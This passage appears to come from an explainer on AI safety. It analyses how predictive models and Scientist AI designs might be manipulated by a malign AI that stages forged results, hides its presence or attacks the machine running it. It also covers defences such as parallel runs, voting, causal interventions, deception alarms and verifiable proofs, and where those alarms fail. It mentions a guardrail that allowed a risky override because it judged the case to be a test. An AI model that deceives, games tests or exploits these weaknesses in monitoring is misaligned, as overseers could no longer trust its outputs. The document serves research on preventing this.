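Developers can also try to change the learned prior. If they remove all AI-written text from the training data, the model might learn never to predict such text, even though it knows that AIs exist. Any AI text they missed would weaken this effect, and a malign AI could still persuade people to write what it wanted. Lucassen and Hubinger consider removing data that suggest a manipulative AI is likely, but warn that this would make the model less capable. Removing such data would be especially unsuitable for a Scientist AI, which needs to know about deception to recognise a forged file.

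### Chaining requests and running them in parallel

Breaking a large request into small steps does not make the result more probable if each step builds on the last. If each of ten steps has a probability of one in four given the steps before it, their joint probability is about one in a million. If the prior probability of an AI that would always stage these results is one in 1,000, the probability that such an AI produced them passes 50% after five steps and reaches 99.9% after ten.

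Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend running separate predictions in parallel and keeping each condition mild. Each of ten parallel runs with a one-in-four condition has a 0.4% chance of predicting the AI. This approach requires a problem that people can divide into independent parts, so it doesn't suit research in which each discovery depends on the previous one.

Risk still accumulates over many runs. If their outcomes are independent, ten runs have a 4% chance of including at least one prediction of the AI. The first such prediction takes about 250 runs on average, and 1,000 runs have about a 98% chance of including at least one.

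The runs may be less independent from the user's point of view. Suppose the model assigns a probability of either 0 or 1 to a malign AI existing, and the user thinks there is a 0.4% chance that it assigns 1. Then either all the runs will be good or all will be bad, so 1,000 runs are no riskier than one. Lucassen and Hubinger add that a manipulative AI could hide its presence to keep the model's probability between 0 and 1. The runs would then be more independent, and at least one bad run would be more likely.

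Majority voting can help when several runs answer the same question. If each run has an independent 0.4% chance of predicting the AI, at least two of three runs will predict it about 0.005% of the time. But voting works only if a single bad prediction can't do harm before the vote. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model predicting a malign AI might produce output that attacks the computer running it.

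Lucassen and Hubinger also compare ways of combining prediction with real work on a two-step plan. The table shows the results of their formulas for two such plans, assuming a 90% prior probability that the world has no manipulative AI. One plan has an easy step with a 90% chance of success and a hard step with a 10% chance, while the other has two steps with a 1% chance each.

| Approach | Steps of 90% and 10% | Two steps of 1% |
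|---|---|---|
| Carry out both steps | 9% | 0.01% |
| Predict both in one run | 45% | 0.09% |
| Predict each in a separate run | 42% | 0.7% |
| Carry out the easier step and predict the harder | 43% | 0.08% |
| Predict the easier step and carry out the harder | 9% | 0.08% |

Under these assumptions, predicting both steps together always does better than predicting one and carrying out the other. Predicting the steps in separate runs does best when both are very unlikely, because combining them would make the condition too rare. The formulas treat the steps as independent and assume that copied research always works. If a result succeeded only by luck in the predicted world, every approach that uses prediction would therefore look better than it is.

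Prediction can also save time. In one of Lucassen and Hubinger's examples, people expect to solve alignment in 35 years and expect powerful AI in 25. If the two times are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of five years, alignment comes first about 8% of the time. Saving ten years on alignment would raise this to 50%, or 45% if the prediction carried a 10% risk of manipulation. Predicting a longer period gives people in the predicted world more time to build a malign AI, so Lucassen and Hubinger recommend dividing long tasks before this risk becomes too large.

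### Setting an outcome instead of observing it

Seeing wet grass makes rain more probable, but wetting the grass with a hose says nothing about whether it rained. A causal model can represent this difference. An intervention, written do(E), sets an outcome E by fiat and cuts its connection to its usual causes. If deception D is a possible cause of E, then

P(D | do(E)) = P(D)

With the original superconductor figures, observing the file raises the probability of AI staging from one in a million to 60%. If the physicist instead asks what would happen if the file existed by fiat, every explanation keeps its prior probability, including AI staging at one in a million.

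Such a query cannot explain how the file came about, because the intervention replaced all of its possible causes. It can predict how investors would react to the file, or what other laboratories would find if they tested the material. It would probably predict failed replications, since the file provides no evidence that the material superconducts.

Someone looking for research would do better to intervene on the circumstances that produce it. She could set research funding to a high level and have the model predict what people would write. The researchers would succeed only as often as the model predicts, and keeping only their successes would mean conditioning on success. If high funding has a probability of one in 100 and leads to success one time in 100, conditioning on both could multiply the probability of deception by up to 10,000. Setting the funding and conditioning only on success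 could multiply it by at most 100.

The 2026 Scientist AI design uses interventions for a narrower purpose. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to treat its own released predictions as interventions, so that releasing one can change the Predictor's beliefs about the future but not the past. They propose training it on statements in do() notation and on simple situations where a prediction affects the outcome. An ordinary language model would need similar training, because it would otherwise treat do(E) in a prompt as ordinary text it has observed.

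Extending this to arbitrary events requires the right causal model, and observations alone may not identify it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of weights recorded in both kilograms and pounds. A model in which the kilogram figure causes the pound figure fits the records as well as one with the reverse causation, but the two predict different results if somebody changes the kilogram figure. A system with the wrong causal direction could therefore change its beliefs about a forger when it shouldn't.

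A Scientist AI can also condition on a fact, which an ordinary predictive model cannot. The physicist could ask what follows if the material superconducts, instead of what follows if a file reports that it does. The explanations in the original table are mutually exclusive, and only a genuine discovery fits this condition, so it no longer favours forged reports. The condition is still rare and could favour strange physical theories.

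This depends on the Predictor interpreting the statement as intended, which Bengio and colleagues propose testing with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. Sutradhar and Roger's experiment suggests that training can help a small language model accept supplied facts, but that it works less reliably for events after the model's training data ended. That is a drawback for requests about the future.

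### Reporting deception in a Scientist AI

The hospital guardrail allowed a risky override because it assigned a 90% probability to the situation being a test, which lowered its average estimate of harm. A Scientist AI could report that 90% as a separate warning. Designers could set a limit on the total probability of deception hypotheses, including staged tests, and send any case above the limit to a person. The 2026 guardrail has no such alarm because it acts only on estimated harm.

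The alarm should use the total probability of deception because many hypotheses that each look negligible can add up. A thousand mutually exclusive forgery explanations with a probability of 0.05% each total 50%. For the superconductor file, fraud and AI staging together have a probability of about two-thirds, which falls to about 2% once the material passes the physicist's own test. An alarm set at 10% would stop her before the test but not after it. The system could also report the prior probability of deception, so she could see how much of the suspicion came from her request.

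The Predictor only approximates the posterior, so the alarm needs a safety margin. Bengio and colleagues show how to set an alarm threshold that allows for a known approximation error. For example, if the error is at most three percentage points, an alarm meant to catch anything above 10% should go off at 7%. They leave measuring this error to future work.

Because the Predictor scores each explanation separately, a detailed story about a forger should not gain credibility merely because the Explainer suggested it.

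However, an explanation gets no separate score if the Explainer never proposes it. If one in 100 proposed explanations involves a forgery, 50 independent samples will include none that do about 61% of the time. Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to consider whether a reported claim is true. Designers could also require it to consider whether the source is trying to mislead.

Bengio and colleagues expect any explanation involving an agent to appear in the sampled explanations if the system can put it into words. They concede that some internal knowledge may never appear there. The alarm also can't detect an agenda-bearing theory that gives false answers without positing a deceiver in the world. It can also go off falsely, because true but surprising evidence can raise the estimated probability of deception. Bengio and colleagues leave empirical tests of contextualization and of the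 Predictor's caution to future work, so their paper gives no error rates from which to estimate how often false alarms would occur.

### Accepting only answers that people can check

A user may be able to accept an answer without trusting its author. A computer can check every line of a formal proof, and a valid proof establishes its theorem whether a person or a deceptive AI wrote it. The same is true of other answers that are hard to find but easy to verify. Hubinger and colleagues mention the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number used as a cryptography challenge. Anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

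This approach works with both predictive models and a Scientist AI, but Hubinger and colleagues doubt that it will be enough. People know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they would want from a powerful AI. The checking software may have flaws, and a valid proof could still contain text that manipulates its readers. Showing people only whether the proof passed would limit the risk of manipulation, because each result gives them one bit of information, but they couldn't learn anything from the proof's contents.

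A proof also establishes only the statement as written. It may show that a program meets a specification that leaves out something people care about. For the physicist, a proof could confirm that superconductivity follows from certain physical assumptions, but she would still have to measure the material to find out whether those assumptions hold.
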